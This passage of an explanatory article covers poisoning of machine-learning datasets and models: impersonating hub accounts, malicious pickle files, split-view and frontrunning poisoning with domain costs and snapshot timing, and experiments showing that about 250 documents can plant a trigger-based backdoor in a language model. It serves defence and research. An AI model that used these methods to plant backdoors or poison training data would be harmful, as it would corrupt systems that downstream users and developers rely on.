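# Poisoned datasets and impersonating accounts in the machine-learning supply chain

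## How datasets and models are published, and where an attacker can enter

The machine-learning supply chain consists of the people, files and services needed before anyone can use a machine-learning system. Few organizations make every part themselves. A company that wants a program to sort customer complaints will usually take a language model trained by one outside group, adjust it on a dataset collected by another, and run the result with software from a third. Much of this material is hosted on hubs, public websites where anyone with an account can upload a dataset or a model for others to download. The best known is Hugging Face, owned by a company of the same name. Security researchers use the word artifact for a dataset, a model, or a file that comes with one.

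Sharing of this kind saves a great deal of work, but it also lets an attacker download a public artifact, alter it, and publish the altered copy from an account that seems to belong to someone the victim trusts. The victim then downloads the copy voluntarily, so the attacker never has to break into the victim's network. The attack relies on both the alteration and the false name, since a convincing impersonation does little damage if the files are sound, and a poisoned dataset from an unknown account attracts few downloads.

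### From the author's account to the company's pipeline

Suppose a university group trains a model to tell favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones and uploads it to Hugging Face. The model is stored in a repository, a folder that keeps a history of its versions, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Each saved change is called a commit and has its own identifier. The repository's address has the form Author/ModelName. The part before the slash is the namespace, which belongs to whoever holds the account. According to Hugging Face's instructions, a user needs only those two names to copy the repository. The owner can put any files in it.

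An engineer at a company finds the model, likes the description on its page, and writes Author/ModelName into a script. The script downloads the files to a laptop for a trial, and later to a training server, where the company fine-tunes the model, or trains it a little further on a smaller dataset of its own. The same line of text may later download the model to the machines that serve customers.

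People trust names at several points along this route. The university group probably started from a pre-trained model and a public dataset, and chose both by name. The engineer saw a familiar university in the account name, but nobody at the company checked that the university had opened the account. The script also makes its request by name. Unless the engineer pinned that request to one commit, the hub returns whatever the account holder uploaded most recently. A new upload, or a new owner of the account, can therefore change what the company runs without anyone at the company deciding to change it. If the company publishes its fine-tuned version, the next user sees the company's name on it and may never check what it was built from.

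### What a model repository holds

Weights, the numbers that training produced, take up most of the space in a model repository. In an example from Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, one model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes in several files, with an index that shows which file holds which part of the network. Nobody can tell what the model will do by reading these numbers. The repository also contains small configuration files. One describes the network's design, and another sets how a language model generates text, for example whether it picks the next word at random from likely candidates. Language models also need a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces, and often a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the model's input format. Some repositories also include Python code, usually because the design is too new or unusual for the standard software.

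The first description a visitor reads is the model card, a text file named README.md with a block of structured fields at the top. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains how the site uses those fields to display the model's licence, its evaluation scores, the datasets "used to train" it, and the base model it derives from. The site infers from the base model field whether the new model is, for example, a fine-tuned or compressed version of its parent, and the uploader can override that inference.

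This information helps users judge a repository, but nearly all of it comes from the uploader. People fill in the fields by hand or with a software library, and the process Hugging Face describes does not include checking the weights against the parent model named on the card. The card is a file in the repository, so an attacker who copies the repository also copies the card, including its licence and scores. Another field lets an owner name a newer version of the model, which may be in a different repository. If that repository names a newer one in turn, the page links to the last in the chain. This helps users of an old model find its replacement, but it also lets whoever controls any repository in the chain change where the link sends visitors.

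### Why loading a file can run code

For a long time the usual format for models was pickle, a Python format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and the software carries them out as it reads the file. Because those instructions can include calls to other functions on the computer, a file can rebuild a working model and also start an unrelated program. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue by the US non-profit research organization MITRE of attack techniques against AI systems, lists pickle as unsafe to load for this reason. Files that end in .bin, .pth or .ckpt are often pickles, and Hugging Face recommends using safetensors, a safer format for weights, instead.

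Attackers can also enter through the Python code that some repositories carry. When a model needs its own code, the loading software can fetch that code from the repository and run it, typically after the user has switched on a setting called a trust flag. Running code from someone else's machine in this way is known as *remote code execution*. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) measured how common it is across five hubs and found around 45,000 repositories that ran arbitrary code while a model was loading. Most custom code exists to make unusual models work, so the figure is not a count of attacks, but it shows how ordinary it has become to run a stranger's code to try a model. The study also found widespread confusion in developers' discussions of trust flags, which makes the flag a weaker safeguard than it looks, because users who don't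 know what it permits can't meaningfully agree to it.

According to MITRE, harmful content in an artifact, including a dataset, can also run through scripts or notebooks bundled with it.

### Poisoned data, altered weights and ordinary malware

Data poisoning means changing training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The review classifier's training set, for example, holds thousands of reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". An attacker copies the set, adds the unusual phrase "blue harbour lamp" to some of the negative reviews, and switches their labels to "positive". A company then trains its classifier on the copy. The classifier learns sensible clues, such as "broke after a week", but it also learns that "blue harbour lamp" outweighs them. Anyone who knows the phrase can then add it to a negative review to get the review classified as positive.

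The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase that activates it is called the trigger. The company's own test reviews do not contain the phrase, so the classifier's measured accuracy looks normal. A trigger can also be a small pattern in an image, and MITRE notes that people may not notice it.

Poisoning does not always involve a trigger. MITRE also lists targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour, and a general loss of quality among the effects of poisoning. The attacker may add, remove or relabel examples, or interfere with the feedback a system continues to learn from. The effect can outlast the data, because taking a poisoned dataset down from a hub does not change the models already trained on it.

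An attacker who alters a model's weights does not need the victim to train anything. The attacker takes a finished model, edits its weights directly or fine-tunes it on poisoned data, and uploads the result. The victim receives a working model with no training data to inspect. PoisonGPT, a model that researchers altered and published under a misspelt name, is an example.

Ordinary malware packaged with a model attacks the computer rather than the model. The model may give flawless answers while the accompanying code copies passwords or opens a connection to the attacker. This code runs as soon as someone loads the file, even if they delete the model a minute later. Poisoned data does harm only after someone trains on it, and altered weights only when someone uses the model. However, security companies have decades of practice in recognizing hostile code, whereas a backdoor in the weights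 consists of slightly different numbers among billions, none of them suspicious on its own.

The three descriptions overlap. Poisoned data does harm only through the weights it produces, so MITRE treats training on poisoned data as one method of poisoning a model. An entry that MITRE added on 31 July 2026, "Modify Prompt Construction Logic", fits none of the three. The attacker rewrites the chat template, or similar material stored in the same file as the weights, so that hidden instructions reach the model with every question. Because the weights are unchanged and the software works as its makers intended, a defender who checks only for strange weights and hostile code could miss the attack.

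### The attacker's sequence in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE built ATLAS to give defenders a common vocabulary for such attacks. Each technique has a number and, since September 2025, one of three maturity ratings, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (in which hired or in-house testers play the attacker) or in a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the catalogue has moved to monthly releases, so numbers and ratings can change quickly.

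The catalogue lists each technique separately, but several entries refer to each other, and they describe the whole attack when arranged in the order an attacker would use them. The ratings in the table come from the July 2026 edition.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002) | Downloads a public dataset or model, ideally one that the victim uses | Realized |
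| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Changes examples, labels or feedback | Realized |
| Establish Accounts (AML.T0021) | Opens accounts on a hub or another service | Realized |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115) | Uploads the altered dataset, model or tool | Realized |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Gains access when the victim adopts the artifact | Realized |

An attacker who starts from a model would replace the poisoning step with "Poison AI Model" (AML.T0018.000), which MITRE rates Demonstrated, or "Embed Malware" (AML.T0018.002), which it rates Realized. The order of the steps can also change. Some datasets are open only to registered users, so the attacker needs an account before getting the data to poison.

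In its definition of "Establish Accounts", MITRE gives three purposes for which attackers create accounts: "for use in targeting", "to gain access to resources needed in" the staging of an attack, and "for victim impersonation". Targeting means choosing and studying a victim. Resources can be a restricted dataset or rented computing power. The phrase "victim impersonation" can be ambiguous on a hub, because there are two victims. One is the organization whose name the attacker borrows, which may never touch the file. The other is the organization that downloads the file and may never learn that the account was false.

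Three separate MITRE ATLAS entries describe how a false account gains credibility. "Impersonation" (AML.T0073) covers posing as a trusted person or organization, including on model repositories. The July 2026 text of "Masquerading" (AML.T0074) includes taking over an account name that its first owner deleted or changed. "AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation" (AML.T0111) does not require impersonating anyone. The attacker builds a record of legitimate projects and real downloads, often publishing harmless versions first, and introduces the harmful version once people depend on the project. MITRE rates the last technique Demonstrated and the other two Realized.

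The July 2026 edition of ATLAS changed the publishing step most. Earlier editions had an entry called "Publish Poisoned Datasets" (AML.T0019), which an archived article about the catalogue from AICSR, a third-party site, still lists among its sample techniques. The older text is still in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* describes an attacker who poisons training data and publishes it as a new dataset or a variant of an existing one. On 31 July 2026 MITRE replaced the ATLAS entry with "Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts" (AML.T0115), which has three sub-techniques covering datasets, models and AI agent tools. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, and their tools are add-ons that let them search, send messages or run code. "Establish Accounts" kept its name and number. Anyone who looks up AML.T0019 from an older incident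 report will not find it in the current file.

The regrouping also makes it easier to compare the evidence for each kind of artifact. MITRE rates the publishing of poisoned models and poisoned agent tools as Realized, which means real attackers have done it. It rates the publishing of poisoned datasets (AML.T0115.000) only as Demonstrated, which means the catalogue records it only in exercises and demonstrations.

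The "Demonstrated" rating is compatible with the "Realized" ratings given to "Training Data Poisoning" in the table and to supply-chain compromise through data (AML.T0010.002), because those two entries are broader. Training data poisoning includes tampering by someone who already has access to the victim's training pipeline, and compromise through data includes traditional malware inside a data file and false labels from a hired labelling service. A real incident of any of these kinds could justify a "Realized" rating even if no poisoned dataset had appeared on a public hub. "Demonstrated" can also be read as a minimum, because a rating can reflect only incidents that came to light, and victims of a backdoor that works as intended have little reason to look for one.

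### Why a company cannot easily prevent the false account

ATLAS links its entry on accounts to a matching one in ATT&CK, MITRE's older and more general catalogue of attacks on computer systems. That entry, *Establish Accounts* (2020, last revised May 2026), describes how attackers build a persona, an invented or borrowed identity with a public history and suitable connections. A persona can span several sites, including GitHub, where programmers share code, and Docker Hub, where they share ready-made software packages. The hacking group APT17 wrote biographical sections for its profiles on Microsoft's TechNet site and posted in forum threads to make the profiles look real. Another group, Contagious Interview, has kept up personas on code repositories to distribute malware.

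According to MITRE, preventive controls do not easily stop the technique, because the attacker acts "outside of the scope of enterprise defenses and controls". A company can filter its email, restrict what its staff install, and monitor its own network, but none of these systems is involved when a stranger registers a name on a hub, because no traffic passes through the company. The same holds for the organization whose name the stranger imitates, which may have no account on that hub.

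The judgement applies only to the victim. The hub's operator sees each registration and can refuse a name, ask for proof of identity, or close an account. But ATT&CK is written for organizations defending themselves, and they will find it hard even to notice the false account. MITRE suggests watching social media for people who falsely claim to work for the organization, though it concedes that most of the activity will stay out of sight and advises defenders to concentrate on later stages of the attack, such as the attacker's first entry into their systems. D3FEND's page for MITRE's *Establish Accounts*, the ATLAS version of the technique, so far links it to no defence and invites readers to contribute the missing information. A company's own controls can first make a difference when it downloads a model from the hub.

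## Poisoning datasets through the websites they are built from

An attacker can sometimes poison a dataset without opening an account on any hub, because the hub doesn't store the data. Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions for pictures, and anyone who wants to train on the pictures has to download them from the websites where they appear. The German non-profit LAION released one such list, LAION-5B, in 2022, with about five billion entries. Copies of all the pictures would take up several hundred terabytes, and publishing them would raise copyright and privacy problems, so LAION leaves the downloading to its users.

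A dataset's list of web addresses stays the same after publication, but the websites change. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) works out how an attacker could use this and what it would cost. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes what a web address serves after the dataset's creators index it and before others download it. Frontrunning poisoning works on sources such as Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and which publishes a full copy of itself on a schedule. The attacker edits a page just before the copy is made, and the copy keeps the edit even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later.

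### How one list can produce two different datasets

Suppose a team building a dataset finds a photograph of an apple on a gardening website in 2021 and records the image's address with the caption "ripe apple on a branch". A year later the gardener stops paying for the site's domain, the name at the start of the address. People rent domains from companies called registrars, and when a rental lapses, anyone can take over the name. The new holder then controls every address under it. A company that downloads the dataset in 2023 requests the old address and receives whatever picture the new holder has put there, still paired with the original caption.

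The buyer does not need to know when the company will download the dataset, because the false picture stays up as long as the buyer keeps paying for the domain. But the buyer cannot change the caption or add lines to the list, and anyone who downloaded the pictures before the purchase is safe. The attack also fails if the company compares the pictures it downloads with the ones originally listed, but most lists gave users no way to do this.

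### What the researchers bought and logged

Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets, three that pair photographs of faces with names and seven that pair images with captions. They looked up every domain listed in each dataset, from two data centres in May 2022 and again from both in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked whether a registrar was offering the name for sale, and left out names that speculators were holding for resale. The last two columns of the table give minimum values.

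| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Share available for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | not given |
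| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

Old lists have decayed the most, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out while the researchers were writing their paper, so they could test it on the day of release. An attacker with $1,000 could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images. The list had taken nearly a year to build, and some of the first websites its creators visited had lapsed before they finished.

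An out-of-date list is dangerous only if people still download from it. To find out whether they did, the team bought six domains for each dataset: the three that hosted the most images among those for sale, and three chosen at random. For twelve months from August 2022, a server recorded every request to these domains. It answered each request for an image with "404 Not Found", the standard reply for a missing page. Downloading software skips such an address, as it would have skipped the expired domain, so the study poisoned nobody's data. Each domain's home page explained the research and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody accepted.

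The server received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other programs that were not downloading the datasets. The researchers therefore identified visitors by internet address and counted one as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the team's domains, including at least one from each of the six. At least half of the visitor's requests to those domains also had to be for images on the dataset's list. For CC-3M, these conditions cut the count from 2,401 visitors a month to 64. Most of the remaining visitors also requested the images in the order of the list, which is random, so a program without a copy of the list would be very unlikely to follow it.

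By this count, the attack could have reached more than 800 downloads over six months. The method misses anyone who spreads a download over several machines, so the true number is probably higher. People also usually draw smaller datasets, such as LAION-Aesthetics, from the billion-image lists instead of downloading the full lists, and a poisoned address in a large list can end up in a smaller one with a different name.

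### The price of 0.01 per cent

Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M for 60 dollars a year, at the prices Google Domains charged in July 2023. The dataset lists about 408 million images, so this is about 40,800 of them, at roughly 0.15 cents each per year.

The cost is low because the attacker pays by the domain, and one domain can host thousands of images. If a domain costs 12 dollars a year, 60 dollars rents five, which would give the attacker about 41,000 of the listed images if each hosts about 8,200. The researchers ranked the domains by images per dollar and assumed that an attacker would start at the top, so later purchases are worse value. With 1,000 dollars, the attacker controls at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 204,000 images, which is about five times the images for seventeen times the money compared with the 60-dollar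 purchase.

It is less clear which datasets the 60-dollar figure covers. The paper's main text applies it to every dataset, the abstract applies it only to LAION-400M and COYO-700M, and the caption of the cost chart qualifies it with "often". For LAION-2B-en, the largest list, the guaranteed minimum share for 1,000 dollars is only 0.01%, so 60 dollars may not have been enough. However, Carlini writes in *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, the abstract of a workshop talk, that the domains the researchers bought did give them control of 0.01% of each dataset.

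### Testing the swapped images

Earlier poisoning experiments on models that learn to match pictures with text had let the attacker rewrite captions as well as images. A domain buyer can change only the images, so the researchers tested whether that was enough. They trained such a model on LAION-400M after replacing some of the images on their own machines. For the label "apple", they chose 1,000 images on cheap expired domains whose captions already contained the word, and replaced them all with one unrelated picture so that the model would learn that this picture showed an apple. They did the same for nine other labels, and the attack worked for six of the ten.

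In a second test, the researchers tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion reject ten harmless pictures as obscene. For each picture, they chose captions that the list marks as unsafe and replaced the images beside them with that picture. The attack worked for nine of the ten. The researchers planted all twenty attacks from the two tests in a single training run, altering about 20,000 of its 408 million images. The run shows that fixed captions do not stop the attack, but with only ten targets of each kind, it gives only a rough success rate.

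The team also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching for domains that had changed both owner and images since each dataset came out. In CC-3M, among domains with more than ten images, it found one, which belonged to a speculator who served an advertisement in place of every picture. It found none in LAION-400M. But about 183 million of LAION-400M's images, spread over 4.2 million domains, had changed in some way by August 2022, and the team sampled only a few thousand of those domains, so it could easily have missed a small attack. MITRE ATLAS lists split-view poisoning as an exercise (AML.CS0025) and records no real incident of it.

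### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Frontrunning does not require the attacker to own anything. Wikipedia forbids programs from collecting its live pages in bulk. It instead offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers use to train language models. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training data for BERT, an influential early language model.

Volunteers remove most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment will rarely be on the page when the snapshot program arrives. An attacker who can predict that moment has much better odds. The program copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. It divided the articles into blocks and went through each block in order of article number, at nearly the same speed every time. The whole job took almost a day. The time at which it would reach a given article was therefore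 roughly

*start of this snapshot + (time the program reached the article last time − start of the last snapshot)*.

An article copied seven hours into one snapshot of Wikipedia would be copied about seven hours into the next. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the time each snapshot starts. The researchers used the public record of edits to estimate when articles had been copied in earlier snapshots, to within 27 minutes on average. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were accurate to within about another 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore expect to make an edit less than an hour before the article was copied. In the researchers' data, about 32% of the edits that volunteers reversed had stayed up for more than an hour.

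The paper's headline estimate is 6.5% of articles, much lower than 32%, because the researchers calculated it more strictly. An edit fails if it comes too late for the copy, or so early that somebody reverts it first. The researchers therefore gave each article a value equal to the probability that nobody had reverted the edit before the copy, or 0 if the edit came too late, and averaged these values to get the exposed share. They knew only an interval for each copying time, so they required the edit to arrive before the interval began and survive until it ended. The 6.5% is the highest share among the lead times they tried.

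That figure is for an attacker who edits every Wikipedia article once without being blocked. At that rate, someone who edits a hundred articles can expect six or seven of the edits to end up in the snapshot. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans offenders, so the researchers expect that an actual attacker would poison well under 6.5% of the encyclopedia. They also picked the best lead time with hindsight, though they think an attacker with more past data could come close to it.

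Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The calculation allows one attempt, but an attacker who cares about a few articles could repeat an edit after each reversion. The team took the reversion times from edits between January 2021 and June 2022 whose comments contained words such as "revert". They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, which shortens some of the times. Edits that nobody reverted are missing from this record. A plausible false date in an obscure article would probably last longer than the obscenities that make up much ordinary vandalism. The researchers made no edits, for ethical reasons, so the 6.5% is calculated from public records and nobody has tested it on the live site.

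In the same calculation for 35 other languages, the exposed share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of the 35 languages, the attack was easier than in English, mainly because a smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy and the copying schedule is easier to predict. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

### The altered ransomware on VirusTotal

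Some shared collections accept files directly from the public, so an attacker does not need to buy a domain or time an edit. For example, anyone can upload a suspicious file to VirusTotal and see which antivirus products detect it. Security companies use the uploads and verdicts to improve their products, including malware classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In a case that MITRE ATLAS dates to 2020 (AML.CS0002), researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had been uploaded to VirusTotal within a short time. They all contained equivalent text, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they had been compiled (turned from source code into a program) at the same time. The researchers concluded that an unknown person had used a publicly available tool to rewrite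 the code of one file and had uploaded the resulting variants. Most of the variants would not run, yet several antivirus vendors began to label them as part of the ransomware family.

MITRE's account goes beyond these observations and the close inferences from them when it claims that the variants "poisoned the dataset" that machine-learning models use to identify this ransomware. The record contains no measurements to support this and lists no references. It does not name a classifier that trained on the files, or give any model's accuracy before and after. Vendors might have labelled the variants using rules that match known pieces of text, without machine learning. The labels may also have been correct, since a broken copy of a ransomware program is still derived from that program. A classifier trained on thousands of broken copies might learn to recognize features of the rewriting tool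 and then flag harmless programs with similar code, but that is a guess. The uploader's purpose is also unknown, since someone testing which variants would escape detection would have left much the same evidence.

MITRE nevertheless classes the case as a real incident. It files the case under "Training Data Poisoning" and supply-chain compromise through data, and rates both techniques "Realized". The case is rather weak evidence for those ratings.

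Later research makes it more plausible that a shared malware collection can carry poisoned data into a classifier, though it does not settle whether the 2020 uploads did so. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues describe "label spoofing", in which an attacker adds a small malicious-looking pattern to harmless software so that antivirus products label it as malware. Classifiers trained on those labels then learn the mistake. This attack differs from the VirusTotal case because its files are harmless and their labels are false.

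### Checking each image against a hash

Carlini and colleagues propose defending against split-view poisoning by adding a cryptographic hash of the image to each line of a dataset's list. The hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes. The dataset's creators compute it when they index the image, and the user's software computes it again after downloading and discards the image if the two values differ. Someone who later buys the domain cannot produce a different image with the same hash, so the check stops the attack if the creators computed the hash before the attacker took over the domain.

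The check also rejects images that website owners have changed for ordinary reasons, such as resizing a photograph or saving it in a smaller format. The team measured this loss on CC-3M, for which it had the original images from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who enforced the check would lose 1.8 million of the images still online, or 62%, and train on a third of the original dataset. Nearly all of those 1.8 million changes were presumably harmless, since the team's search of the same dataset for hijacked domains had found only the speculator with the advertisements.

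A perceptual hash avoids much of this loss because it stays the same when an image changes only slightly. COYO-700M has included one since its release. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original, so this check gives little protection against an attack.

This problem doesn't arise when the publisher hosts the files. In *File checksums*, a discussion on Hugging Face, jwkirchenbauer asked for hashes to verify a large dataset after downloading it, and a Hugging Face employee replied that the company's storage system already named each file by its hash. Nobody resizes those files before they are downloaded, so the check loses no data. Publishers of image lists usually can't host the images, for the same reasons of money, privacy and copyright that led them to publish lists.

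A company can at least record what it received. Trail of Bits' tool *Datasig* (2025) computes a compact fingerprint of a whole dataset, so people can compare training data without exchanging it. Two teams that downloaded from the same list of URLs a year apart could use these fingerprints to find out how much their copies differ, but they would still have to distinguish tampering from dead links and resized photographs.

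The loss of images to hashing also came up during the paper's peer review for a security conference in 2024. The reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so does not reveal a new kind of weakness. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that people have a good reason to omit them because they exclude usable images. The reviewers have a point about novelty, but for a company deciding whether to train on one of these lists, it matters more that the known remedy discards most of the data.

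### Giving editors more time before a snapshot

Hashes do not help against frontrunning, because the poisoned page is exactly what Wikipedia copied. One of two schedule changes the researchers suggest instead is for Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when to edit a page. By the team's figures, editors of English Wikipedia take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If the copying took 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would be on the page for about a tenth of that time, so random ordering would protect roughly 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles.

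The remaining 10% is not directly comparable with the 6.5% estimated for the existing system, because the 6.5% rests on worst-case assumptions about timing and the 10% is based on an average. It is fairer to compare the 10% with the rougher finding that 32% of reversions come more than an hour after the edit. On that basis, a random order would cut the attacker's success by about two-thirds.

Alternatively, Wikipedia could make the copy, hold it back for a day or so, and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. It would have to ignore changes from everyone else, or attackers could use the wait to delete good material. Of the vandalism that editors eventually revert, they catch about 50% within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a day's wait would catch most of it. The delay looks like the better of the two fixes, since it works even when the attacker knows the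 schedule, and few people who train models need a copy less than a day old.

Both changes work only if someone notices the edit. Attackers could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators, return from new accounts after each reversion, or make small changes that seem correct to a human reader. Hashes and delays also do little to protect Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages that many language models train on, because it has no trusted first version to compare with and no editors who review each page. The team suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many separate websites, so an attacker would have to control many sites, but leaves the details to later work.

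### Which datasets have adopted the fixes

PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study, but neither had an official downloader. Of the six most popular unofficial scripts for each, the researchers found only one that checked the hashes. After the team contacted the maintainers, six more datasets released hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, and the three lists that make up LAION-5B. The paper's comparison table still lists all six as having no hashes, apparently because it records their state before the warning. At that time LAION-5B had hashes only of the addresses and captions, which do not protect the images. Three more datasets, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, were released without hashes in 2023, after the first version of the paper.

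Users also have to switch the check on. The researchers added it as an option to img2dataset, the program that sent about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional too because, in the researchers' words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

These adoption figures come from the paper's 2024 version, so they do not show how many lists had hashes in 2025 or 2026, or how many users checked them. LAION has since released Re-LAION-5B, which removes links to potentially illegal material, but removing some links does not protect the images behind the others. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots before the paper appeared, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the order or timing of the copies.

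## How many poisoned examples are enough

An attacker who buys expired domains may control only 0.01% of a large dataset. Whether that is enough depends on how a model learns from rare examples. Researchers usually describe the amount of poison as a poisoning rate, the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of examples. If 50 of the 10,000 reviews in a training set carry the attacker's phrase and a false label, the rate is 0.5%. For language models, researchers often count tokens (words and pieces of words) instead of examples.

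Suppose the owner of the review set adds 90,000 honest reviews, reducing the poisoned share to 0.05%. If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data, the attacker now has to plant 500 poisoned reviews to get the same effect. If it needs a fixed number of examples, the original 50 still work and the added reviews don't help. Developers train larger models on more data, so a backdoor that needed a fixed share would become harder to plant as models grew.

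Most early experiments assumed that an attacker could poison a fixed share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) set that share at 0.1%, which is a billion tokens in a dataset of a trillion. They trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples mattered.

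### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published a direct test, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained 72 language models from scratch, keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text.

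The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (individual weights). The team trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. It mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and trained three models for each combination.

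Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. Someone could put such a trigger on a website to stop language models from using its content.

To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is roughly one divided by the probability of the average token, so a value of 100 means that the average token had a probability of about 1%. Random text has a much higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded by that point.

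The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents but failed on all four with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The table compares 250 documents with the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues had assumed.

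| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The effect varied somewhat with model size. In charts Anthropic published with the study, 250 poisoned documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and that of the other three by roughly 400 to 500. The smallest model also took longest to learn the backdoor. With 500 documents, the four models' curves nearly coincide. The team trained models with 100 and 250 documents but no number in between, so the minimum could be well below 250.

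Text and model size also grew together in the main comparison, so two effects could have cancelled out. More clean text may weaken a backdoor, while a larger model may learn more from each example. The runs with half and twice the data separate these effects, but they cover only a fourfold range. Developers often train on far more text relative to model size. Zhang and colleagues' 100 billion tokens were only about 5% of the full training run for OLMo, an open model. That full run used nearly 300 tokens per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter version.

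### When the rate does matter

Souly and colleagues then varied the rate directly. They resumed training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway snapshot that its makers had released. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often.

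Models learn from one batch of examples at a time, and the attack needed more poisoned examples when the team crowded many of them into one batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate learning steps on the poison. If an attacker has a few hundred documents in a huge dataset, they are spread across batches automatically.

The poisoning rate remains a useful measure of damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data without planting a backdoor and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. They write the poisoning rate as ε and the relative increase in perplexity as Δ, and find approximately

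*Δ = C × ε^a*,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Standard theory would give a = 2. A little poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and a fully trained model sits at the bottom of a valley, where a small move raises the error by the square of the distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. The paper explains this with a mathematical model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information.

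Clean data dilutes an attack that aims to make a model worse in general. It probably dilutes a backdoor much less, because the backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so the model sees few examples that contradict what it learned from the poison.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

After pre-training a language model on general text, developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. A backdoor planted in pre-training has to survive both steps to affect most users.

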